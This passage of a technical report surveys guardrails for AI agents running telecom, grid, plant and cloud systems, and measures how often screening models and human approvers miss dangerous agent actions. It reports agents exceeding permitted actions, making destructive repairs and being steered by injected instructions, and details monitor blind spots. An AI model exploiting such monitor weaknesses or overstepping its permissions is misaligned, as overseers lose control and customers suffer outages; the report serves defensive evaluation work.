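Caps on the size and speed of changes stop small errors from adding up to a severe one. If the telecom operator's staff notice a repeated mistake within an hour, a cap of 100 cell changes an hour keeps the loss to 600,000 customer-minutes, which is below the limit for a severe error. The agent averages about 20 changes an hour, so the cap would rarely delay useful work. The cap works however badly the agent behaves, as long as no single cell change can do much more harm than expected. But it can't protect the core network, where a single wrong change is a severe error.

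An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues mention one that keeps a lift's doors closed while the lift is moving. A telecom interlock could keep a router in service whenever its partner is out of service.

Automatic rollback limits how long an error lasts. In a timed rollback, a router applies a new configuration and restores the old one unless it receives confirmation within, say, ten minutes. This works even if the change cuts the router off from the agent and from staff, because the timer runs on the router. If the router serves 5,000 customers, an error causes at most 50,000 customer-minutes of outage before the rollback begins. An error in the network core that cuts off 400,000 customers exceeds the limit in two and a half minutes, so a ten-minute timer would be far too slow.

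The earlier settings also have to suit current conditions. Returning a grid to its midday settings at 7 p.m. could overload it.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback controller can always keep the system safe | The model is accurate, and the decision module and fallback controller keep running |
| Shield | The system never breaks the written rules | The model includes everything the equipment might do |
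| Barrier function | The safety margin never falls below zero | The equipment can respond strongly and quickly enough, and disturbances stay within known bounds |
| Reachability check | The new configuration obeys the operator's rules | Routers behave as modelled, and the list of rules is complete |
| N-1 check | The grid survives the loss of any one component | Measurements are current, and only one component fails |
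| Change cap | Total harm in a given period stays below a limit | The harm from each change has a known maximum, and the agent has no way round the cap |

Most of these guarantees depend on a model, which can be wrong. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield automatically wins if the tank does something that the model rules out, so the guarantee does not cover a real tank that behaves that way. Damare and colleagues compared their model with a more detailed simulator and found that the voltages differed by no more than 0.08% in the configuration they used for the switching test. The module switched 0.46% below the limit, which left room for that error, but a real grid could differ from the model by more. They also tested only runs in which the battery stayed in one mode, because it follows different equations when charging and discharging.

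*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, a barrier function can guarantee only a looser limit than the original. Suppose a faulty pipe adds 0.2 litres a second to the 100-litre tank. If the guardrail controls a drain pump as well as the inlet valve, the level can settle as high as 102 litres, and the operator can set the limit at 98 to compensate. If it controls only the inlet valve, the level can keep rising indefinitely, because closing the valve doesn't remove any water.

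False readings are more dangerous because they can make a guardrail do harm. If the tank's gauge reads five litres low, even a perfect barrier function will let the tank fill to 105 litres. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation sensor could lead the F-16's system to roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks for failures and won't intervene if equipment it relies on has failed. For an AI agent, the operator also needs a rule that the agent loses permission to issue the commands a guardrail checks when that guardrail is out of service.

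The guardrail's computer can also fail. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains. If an operating-system fault stops the decision module or the fallback controller, the design no longer guarantees safety. Running both on hardware separate from the agent's reduces this risk.

Many proofs also assume that there is a safe state and enough time to reach it. A car can stop, but a grid, a water system or an emergency-call network has no safe "off" state. If a water company shuts down its pumps, pressure falls, dirty water can seep into the pipes and fire hydrants may run dry. Planes can't stop in mid-air either, so their fallback can be a circling pattern that they can maintain safely. For a telecom network, the equivalent might be the last tested configuration, with engineers in charge.

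Sometimes the rules conflict. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated mine whose pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because pumping could ignite the gas. The designers had assumed that the two would never coincide. A fixed shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run. When the researchers let high water and methane occur together, it failed in every run, because neither pumping nor stopping obeyed both rules.

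The proposed remedy detects the broken assumption and rewrites the rules automatically. The new rules require pumping only when there is no methane, and assume that the methane will eventually clear for long enough to pump. The remedy succeeded in every run, but success meant satisfying the rewritten rules. In a real mine, the change would mean accepting a risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. That is probably the right choice, but people should make it in advance rather than leave it to software during an emergency.

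Operators may turn off a guardrail that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16's system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Its designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions in their requirements. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to decide how late the system should act. Infrastructure operators could run a similar trial before enforcing a new limit by recording for a few weeks which actions it would have blocked.

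### A learned boundary for language-model agents

Engineers can write equations for a tank, but not for every situation a language-model agent might encounter. In the 2026 conference paper *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues instead learned the safety boundary from simulated outcomes. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate from a text description how close the system would come to failure if the guardrail took the safest available actions from then on. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is zero or negative, the guardrail substitutes its own action.

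In the main test, the guardrail steered a simulated car between obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the exact positions instead of text describing them failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4%, though much stronger models have appeared since.

In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring each of eight carts under a $50 budget by removing no more than five items. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven carts, while smaller untrained models succeeded with four or five, but eight carts are too few to support firm conclusions.

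In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver instead of steering. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers told the guardrail the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not how well it could judge danger.

These results are good evidence that a guardrail can do more than refuse actions, but they fall far short of a guarantee. The guardrail overestimated its ability to recover. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its fallback then failed to recover. That is far too unreliable for core changes, so the telecom operator could use such a guardrail only as an extra precaution, within fixed limits.

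A proof covers every state in the model, including untested ones, but evidence for a learned boundary comes only from the situations in its training and tests, so the operator must again rely on counting trials. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably labels each outcome as safe or unsafe, which many fields lack, and that they trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of safety.

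Engineers can sometimes prove that a learned boundary is correct. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes methods that translate a neural network and the system's equations into a logical formula, then use a solver to look for any state that violates the safety conditions. Damare and colleagues included a similar option that also uses each violation the solver finds to train the network further. Their network had only two hidden layers, and the system had known equations. A guardrail that uses a billion-parameter language model to read descriptions of a telecom network meets neither condition, so it is unlikely to be proved correct soon.

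### Why emergency stops are not enough

An emergency stop halts a process that appears to be causing harm. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that refineries and chemical plants already use automatic shutdown systems. With AI, a stop may come too late, and Smith (2026) gives a similar warning in the title of *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. In the telecom example, a wrong core change becomes a severe error after two and a half minutes, when staff may still be reading the first alarms. The Iberian grid collapsed even faster, and a database may be deleted before anyone sees an alarm.

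Limits should therefore act before a command runs, but even that can be too late if they check only one step ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether a car's next action would cause a crash. Stopping the simulation when the monitor gave a warning produced the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without the monitor, and a real car can't stop instantly in front of an obstacle. Adding a separately trained recovery controller did not substantially improve the success rate, because the monitor often warned only once a crash was unavoidable. A check has to intervene while the fallback controller can still recover, as Simplex does.

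An emergency stop is still useful for slow or repeated errors and for dangers that no rule covers. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive stop that will end the incident, and knowing who controls it. The telecom operator could revoke the agent's permission to change one region, revoke all its permissions to make changes, or cut its connection to the supplier's model. EngX suggests a safe mode in which the AI can still summarise and draft but can't act, and recommends practising the switch to that mode.

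Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause an outage. For example, if it has withdrawn one route and not yet added the replacement, traffic has no path. The stop procedure should therefore finish or reverse the current step without involving the agent. If the agent is continuously controlling voltage or pressure, the procedure also has to start the fallback controller.

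## Experiments with AI operators in simulators and test networks

The proofs behind fallback controllers and shields don't show how well the AI system inside them does its job. To test that, researchers give the system a simulated grid, a replica of a plant or a small cloud service, introduce a fault and let it act. They can then measure task success (whether the system fixed the fault or kept the service running) and harmful side effects (whatever else it damaged). Most published tests focus on task success, and few count severe errors.

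### Learned controllers for power grids

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first, which used a test grid with 14 substations. Entrants wrote controllers that relieved overloaded lines by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines are in service and how they connect inside each substation. Rerouting power this way is cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many combinations to search by hand.

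The competitions ran until 2023. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, lists trust and carbon-neutral grids as topics of later rounds. Most of the strong entries used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results, but they also relied on fixed rules. They acted only when a line's load passed a threshold, and many simulated several promising actions before choosing one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) warns that entrants had partly tuned their methods to the competition set-ups.

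Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, again used the 14-substation grid, this time with a controller modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves. Their 1,004 scenarios were each 8,064 time steps long, and a run ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Controller | Average share of the scenario survived |
|---|---|
| Simple learned controller (DQN) | 1.1% |
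| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Learned controller that adjusts power stations | 20.7% |
| Learned controller that changes topology | 40.3% |
| Best earlier type of learned controller | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style controller | 98.4% |

The simple learned controller did much worse than taking no action, so its commands probably brought the grid down. The reward also mattered a great deal. The AlphaZero-style controller did best when the researchers rewarded it only for keeping the grid running. With a reward that also covered costs and spare capacity, it survived 56% of the scenario.

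An average survival of 98.4% doesn't show how many blackouts there were. Two of the 101 scenarios could have collapsed at the start, or almost all of them could have collapsed just before the end. The reported standard deviation of 515 steps is consistent with about six collapses, each losing roughly 2,200 steps. A collapse is a severe error, so a grid operator would need that count more than the average. The average was also taken at the best point in training. Zetto and colleagues say they tested on scenarios kept out of training, but they call the same 101 scenarios training scenarios in a note to their results. The test grid also had only 14 connection points, while real transmission grids have thousands.

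Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Operation*, tested what a safety constraint adds. The constraint was a shield that simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if a line would overload. In 20 runs of up to 200 steps, Malik cut a line and compared three designs:

| Design | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
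| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival but did not keep the lines within their limits, since the peak load still reached 114%. When the shield blocked an action, it did nothing instead, which can also be unsafe after a line is lost. The two-level controller, which chose from a short list of simple switching actions, hardly needed the shield.

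On a larger grid, every design survived all 200 steps with or without the shield, so that test could not show any effect on survival. The study is also small. With no collapses in twenty runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 14%. The published text is rough and still contains a note about inserting the charts.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) builds the constraint into training instead, using a language model to filter or refine the examples the controller learns from. Such training can make dangerous actions rarer, but unlike a fixed limit, it can't rule them out.

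### Rebooting a plant on the evidence of six packet counts

In industrial control, an AI system can cause an outage while trying to prevent one. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a replica of a small plant against intruders. The replica had two water tanks, a controller for each, and three computers for staff to supervise them.

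Every 30 seconds the agent received six counts, one of data packets crossing between the parts of the network and one for each of the three computers and two tank controllers. From these it estimated how far an intruder had got. It could then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

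The best version of the agent kept 500 guesses about the state of the network and updated them with each set of counts. Le and Stadler tested it against three types of attacker, with 20 runs for each type and 100 decisions per run. This version performed almost as well as an idealised agent that could see everything the attacker did.

The paper gives no error rate for needless resets or for attacks that the agent failed to stop. Its only score is a running total of penalty points, with 10 added for each period in which an attacker has corrupted a tank process and 3 for each reset of a tank process. Three periods of tampering and ten needless resets therefore both add 30 points, though a plant manager would regard them very differently. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety.

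Every test run also included an attacker, whereas a real plant is free of intruders nearly all the time. A day has 2,880 half-minute periods, so an agent that needlessly rebooted something in one quiet period in 1,000 would do so about three times a day, and the error would not have shown up in these tests.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out another weakness. The agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behavior, so it had a description of its opponent in advance. The agent beat a simpler threshold rule, but the paper shows this only in the training simulator, not on the replica plant.

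### Repairing cloud services

Researchers have tested language-model agents more in cloud operations than in grids or plants. *RIVA* (2026) describes a widely used test environment, AIOpsLab, which Microsoft Research developed. AIOpsLab starts a small online application, introduces a fault and asks an agent to detect, locate, explain or repair it. AIOpsLab and a similar environment, ITBench, both run their applications on Kubernetes, software that manages the many separate programs in a cloud service. Kubernetes groups these programs into units called pods, which it can restart.

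Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around a rule they call transactional no-regression: a repair attempt must not leave the service worse than before. They score how bad a state is as

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the operator chooses the weights. Each attempt then follows three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
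2. It runs a repair plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes all of them.

In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state. Since no attempt ends at a higher severity than it began, a series of attempts can't either.

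The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo is exact. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo is difficult when a command affects an application's own data or an outside system, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

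The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In the faulty-version example, customers experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes, and nothing limits how high severity can go before then. A 20-command attempt on the fictional telecom operator's core could easily last longer than the two and a half minutes it takes a bad change there to become a severe error. The severity score excludes harm that triggers no alert, such as the loss of old billing records.

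The ability to undo improved task success. Using the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 AIOpsLab problems. It repaired three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. The evaluation measured success, time, steps and cost, but not how often an attempt made the service worse or whether any undo failed.

STRATUS also repaired nine of 18 ITBench problems, but in eight problems it removed the fault by restarting pods one by one. This worked because the artificial fault disappeared when the affected pod restarted. A real configuration mistake would remain after a restart.

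Newer models do better on the same problems, but less well on unfamiliar ones. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested agents on 90 problems, three times each, both with and without unrelated minor faults in the background. These are the repair rates for STRATUS with the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Type of problem | No background faults | Background faults |
|---|---|---|
| 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench | 83% | 69% |
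| 43 new problems of similar types | 81% | 64% |
| 13 problems of new types | 59% | 31% |

The new types included failing disks and overloads that sustain themselves after their cause is gone. Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same model, repaired about three-quarters of them in both conditions. Across all agents and conditions, overall repair rates ranged from 40% to 79%.

In 22% to 62% of the cases where agents misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired it. Such repairs can take a lot of trial and error. Without background faults, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. On live infrastructure, each extra attempt means more changes that could go wrong.

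### Whether a repair damaged anything else

An agent can clear an alert by doing harm, for example by deleting customers' orders when the queue of orders is too long. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench passes a repair if the alert has cleared. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compared the main test environments and found no stated check for collateral damage in AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym.

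Their own environment requires a repair to pass two sets of checks. The first measures speed and errors for three minutes while simulated customers keep using the service. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair holds, protected data is intact and the agent changed only what it was allowed to. In 3,000 trials with models from five companies, the best configuration passed 64.3%.

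This is the best of these tests for judging side effects, but it still doesn't produce a rate of severe errors. It counts a trial as a failure whether the agent leaves the original fault in place or destroys data. Fu and colleagues sort the failures into classes, but they put each trial in the first class that fits, and the first class is for agents that never declared they had finished. An agent that made a forbidden change and then ran out of time would therefore count as unfinished. The agents also had narrow permissions, which was sensible but prevented some of the worst mistakes they might have made.

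Studies that Fu and colleagues cite suggest that harmful or invalid actions are common when researchers look for them. In one, 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. In another, coding agents with vague instructions went beyond their permitted actions in 56% to 68% of runs. On live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93% of faults, compared with 18% for the best automated system.

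### A limit to reversible steps that nobody tested

SENTINEL-RL, the intruder-response system with three classes of action, takes only reversible actions on its own and leaves irreversible ones to people. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how fast the system loads data, how quickly it raises an alert and how accurately it detects intruders, but they did not test the restriction on irreversible actions.

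They could not have done so with the agent they evaluated. Four of its five actions look up information and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict, so none changes the network. The timed trials ended when a recommendation appeared on an analyst's screen, after a median of 6.3 seconds. The paper also describes rollback scripts and a digital twin for trying out each response, but reports no trial of either.

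The detection results show why such a trial would matter. On eight days of recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the events the system flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks. If it had automatically quarantined every account it flagged, about one quarantine in 11 would have affected an innocent user. Those quarantines might be reversible, but the evaluation doesn't show whether reversal would work or how long it would take. The paper is also inconsistent about what the system may do without human approval. One passage allows it to take reversible steps automatically, but another requires a person to approve any change to the infrastructure.

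### Evidence thins as agents gain authority

| Test | Scale | Task success | Side effects | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 101 scenarios | 98.4% of steps survived | Not reported | Collapses end a run, but no count given |
| Malik | 20 runs with a line cut | All 200 steps survived with the full design | Line loads | Collapses only |
| Le and Stadler | 60 runs | Close to an agent that sees everything | Resets, as part of a total cost | Not counted |
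| Chen and colleagues | 31 repair problems | 18 repaired | Undone if severity rises, but not counted | Not counted |
| Clark and colleagues | 90 problems, three runs each | 40% to 79% repaired | Not checked | Not counted |
| Fu and colleagues | 3,000 trials | Up to 64.3% passed | Checked in every trial | Not separated from lesser failures |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Eight days of recorded logins | 87% of attacks found | None possible | Not counted |

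In a survey drawing on 185 sources, Bilal and colleagues found the same pattern across network and cloud operations. Evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configurations and for closed-loop control. They did not count evidence about one thing as evidence about another. For example, a network verifier's long record supports using it as a guardrail, but it doesn't show that a language-model agent has ever worked safely behind one.

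Cost is probably one reason for the gap. A researcher can reuse recorded data for any number of diagnosis questions, but each repair needs a running system that the agent is free to break. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the two largest diagnosis tests have 754 and 1,079 tasks, while the tests on live systems have 3 to 106. OperAID, which has three tasks, is the only one they describe as using a telecom core. *Incident-Arena* came out after the survey's search ended in August 2026 and narrows the gap for cloud repairs, but not for telecom networks or industrial plants.

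### Why a few hundred runs miss a one-in-a-million error

An agent that makes a severe error once in a million runs has only about a 0.03% chance of making one in a test of 300 runs. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a severe error rule out only error rates above about 1%, but the telecom operator's limit for each core change is 2.7 in a million.

Larger totals can overstate how much was tested. The 3,000 trials in *Incident-Arena* cover only 20 faults, so they can't show how an agent would react to a different one. The grid scenarios of Zetto and colleagues contain about 814,000 time steps but far fewer independent decisions, because neighbouring steps have nearly the same demand and line loads, and in the standard set-up the controller intervenes only when a line passes 98% of its limit.

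A few hundred runs are still enough to reject a bad agent. If an agent makes a severe error once in 100 runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of exposing it. Small tests are most useful early on, when an operator is deciding which agents to exclude.

### Digital twins and where they mislead

An operator can run a digital twin millions of times without risk to customers, which seems to solve the problem of having too few trials. The twin can be used to train an agent, test a command before it runs on the live system, or replay an old outage. All three uses depend on how closely the twin matches the real system.

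Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom company, had an outage after a routine configuration change that had passed all its standard laboratory tests. Cisco's Outshift unit and Swisscom recreated the change in a digital twin, where AI agents ran the tests. The tests found the misconfiguration that had caused the outage, and the corrected change passed. Outshift argues that physical laboratories are slow and costly and can't fully reproduce a live network.

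The case is good evidence that laboratory tests can miss a dangerous change. It is weaker evidence that the twin is effective, because the account comes from the company developing the product and covers one outage whose cause was already known. The account also has no figures for how many harmless changes the twin would have flagged or how many other dangerous changes it would have missed.

Twins usually mislead because they leave something out, as Le and Stadler's simulator clearly shows. They trained their agent in a fast simulator built from 14 days of measurements on the replica plant. A full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would have needed about 100 million measurements, or 95 years at the same pace. They had 40,000, so they assumed traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. In the simulator, a reboot by the agent therefore has no direct effect on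 packet counts, although real machines exchange fewer packets while they restart. As the researchers had expected, the agent's costs were higher on the replica than in the simulator. The replica ran in software containers, so a real plant could differ further.

Tests can also give a twin an unfair advantage. Malik's shield predicted each action's effect with a model of the same simulated grid that the action then changed. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for that model. The ITBench faults that vanished on restart are a similar problem, because an agent that practised there could learn a habit that fails on real equipment. A twin of Rogers' network would have predicted the 2022 crash only if it had included the limit on how much routing information the core routers could process.

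An operator can measure a twin's accuracy by replaying past changes without telling the people who run the twin which were good and which were bad. False alarms are easy to count this way. If the twin wrongly flags 5% of harmless core changes, the telecom operator, which makes ten a day, will average one false alarm every two days. Missed dangers are much harder to count because few past changes caused severe outages. If the operator has five such cases and the twin catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 45%.

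The operator can also compare the twin's forecast with what happens after each change. In the telecom example, this gives 490 comparisons a day for antennas and similar cell equipment, but only ten for the core, where an error matters most. A twin that accurately predicts dropped calls after an antenna tilt may still be wrong about the core.

Using one twin both to train an agent and to check its commands is particularly risky. If the twin overstates a link's capacity, the agent learns to send too much traffic over that link, and the check approves the commands that do so. The operator should therefore enforce its fixed limits even on commands that pass the simulation, and set those limits from measurements of the real equipment.

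## How often screening models and human approvers catch a dangerous action

Many operators rely on the judgement of a checker, either a screening model or a person who approves each command. The checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Judging a checker requires both rates, because blocking every action would bring the miss rate to zero but the false-alarm rate to 100%.

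The fictional telecom operator's agent issues about 18 severe commands a year. If a checker is the only guardrail, it must miss no more than one in 1,800 of them. In the tests below, the best screening models missed a few per cent of dangerous actions, while others missed most. People missed between 24% and 86%.

### Predicting where a step leads

Some dangerous actions look harmless one at a time. An agent may find an internal file, move it to a work folder and later create a public link to it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a screening model that tries to anticipate such outcomes:

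1. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the agent's run so far.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts what the summary would be afterwards.
3. From this prediction it calculates one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up over several steps. It smooths the second score over recent steps.
4. If the immediate score passes a strict threshold, the model blocks the action. If the two scores combined pass a separate threshold, it holds the action for a cautious response, such as asking a person. Otherwise the action passes.

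Lin and colleagues set the thresholds with runs they knew to be safe. They recorded the highest score in each run, then chose a threshold that only a fixed share of those scores exceeded. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

The model takes 25 milliseconds per check on average, while two rivals that reason with a language model took between 5 and 19 seconds. Its accuracy depended heavily on the test:

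| Test set | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (also used for training) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift test used runs kept out of training. Its percentages match one miss in 27 dangerous runs and one false alarm in 27 safe ones. With so few runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 16%. The model missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs on the other three sets, where the researchers did not adjust the thresholds. A run counts as caught if the model intervenes at any point, even after the harm has occurred.

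In a live trial with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard raised the number of dangerous tasks that ended safely from 9 to 35 out of 48, compared with 32 for the next-best screening model. With DreamGuard, the agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, down from 49.

### The same action in a different state

Restarting a server is safe while its partner is running but dangerous otherwise. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether screening models notice such differences in ordinary desktop work. In one task, a user asks an agent to clear YouTube from the browsing history. The researchers kept the instruction but added other websites to the history, so that deleting everything would now destroy records the user wanted to keep.

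The test used 45 tasks like this, made from ones the agent could already complete. Working alone, the agent finished 28 safely and broke a safety condition in the other 17. When the best screening model checked every step, the agent again finished 28 safely but broke a condition in 15. The screening model halted the other two runs, which ended when the agent ran out of retries. One of those had been unsafe without screening and the other had been safe. Screening also turned one unsafe run into a safe one.

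The same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had done much better on single actions. It correctly classified 80% of 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Its published scores imply that it recognised about 69% of the unsafe actions and called about 9% of the others unsafe. It made no mistakes on actions from the original tasks but mislabelled half of those from the altered ones. The paper doesn't report the delay. Stronger models have come out since, but a good score on routine commands is still weak evidence that a screening model will detect an unusual network state.

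### Telling the agent to stop if unsure

An operator can also ask the agent to check itself. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, smart locks and traffic controls. The instructions were harmless but left out details that mattered for safety. One prompt told the agents they could stop at any time, and another told them they must stop if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A separate language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

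Permission to stop raised the average safety score by 0.17. The order to stop raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Models responded very differently:

| Model | Tasks stopped | Safety without the order | Safety with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The researchers chose tasks with hidden risks, so the small loss of helpfulness doesn't show how often a cautious agent would abandon safe work. They report no miss rate, false-alarm rate or delay. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it isn't an independent guardrail because it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, which overconfident agents do badly.

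### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a screening model checks commands instead of the user being asked to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit those within a project, without a check. The screening model reviews riskier actions, such as commands that run other programs, in two stages. The first stage decides quickly and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action and can clear it. Neither stage reads the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the screening model to make a bad decision.

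Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and misses on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The first stage of the screening system alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the staff-session actions. The two stages together missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. Because there were only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

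In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

An independent test produced much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The products' own checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the task and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. They were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

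The main cause was missing information. Of 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that only the user's own files were meant. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
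|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

In tests of ten model settings under the same procedure, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%. Adding the results of earlier commands and details such as each target's owner cut them to 1%. Stronger models did not reliably reduce misses, and neither did extra information about the targets when the limits were unstated. When the agents were given the limits, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

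These are best-case figures, because the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key and the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. But the telecom operator can apply the remedy with little effort, by stating which region, equipment and hours each job covers.

Limits also have to be mandatory, not just clear. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 forbidden actions despite rating their authorisation as low. For 15 of them, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A rule that no risk score could override would have stopped them.

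### Running the command before judging it

A checker that reads only the command can't detect danger hidden in a script that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a checker that saves the state of an isolated workspace and then runs the command there. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state.

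Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless underlying code.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

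Predicting the effects reduced harm, but it took observing them to reduce false alarms. On the same tasks, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe versions and let 62.7% of the dangerous ones end in harm. Caper's median decision time was 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

The method works for software because a computer can restore files exactly. An operator can't run a command on a real pumping station and then undo the effects, so they have to rely on a digital twin. Because the twin only predicts those effects, it may prevent fewer false alarms.

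Even when a screening model detects a danger, the agent may not avoid it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested existing screening models on attacks that slip malicious instructions into an agent's work. The models detected 59% of the attacks on average, but at most about 37% of the detected attacks failed. The researchers' own system can allow a plan, refuse it or tell the agent to revise it. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 74% to 10%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28% to 69%. For infrastructure, the screening model's verdict should control whether the command can run, and any advice to the agent should be in addition to that control.

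### Why most alarms are false

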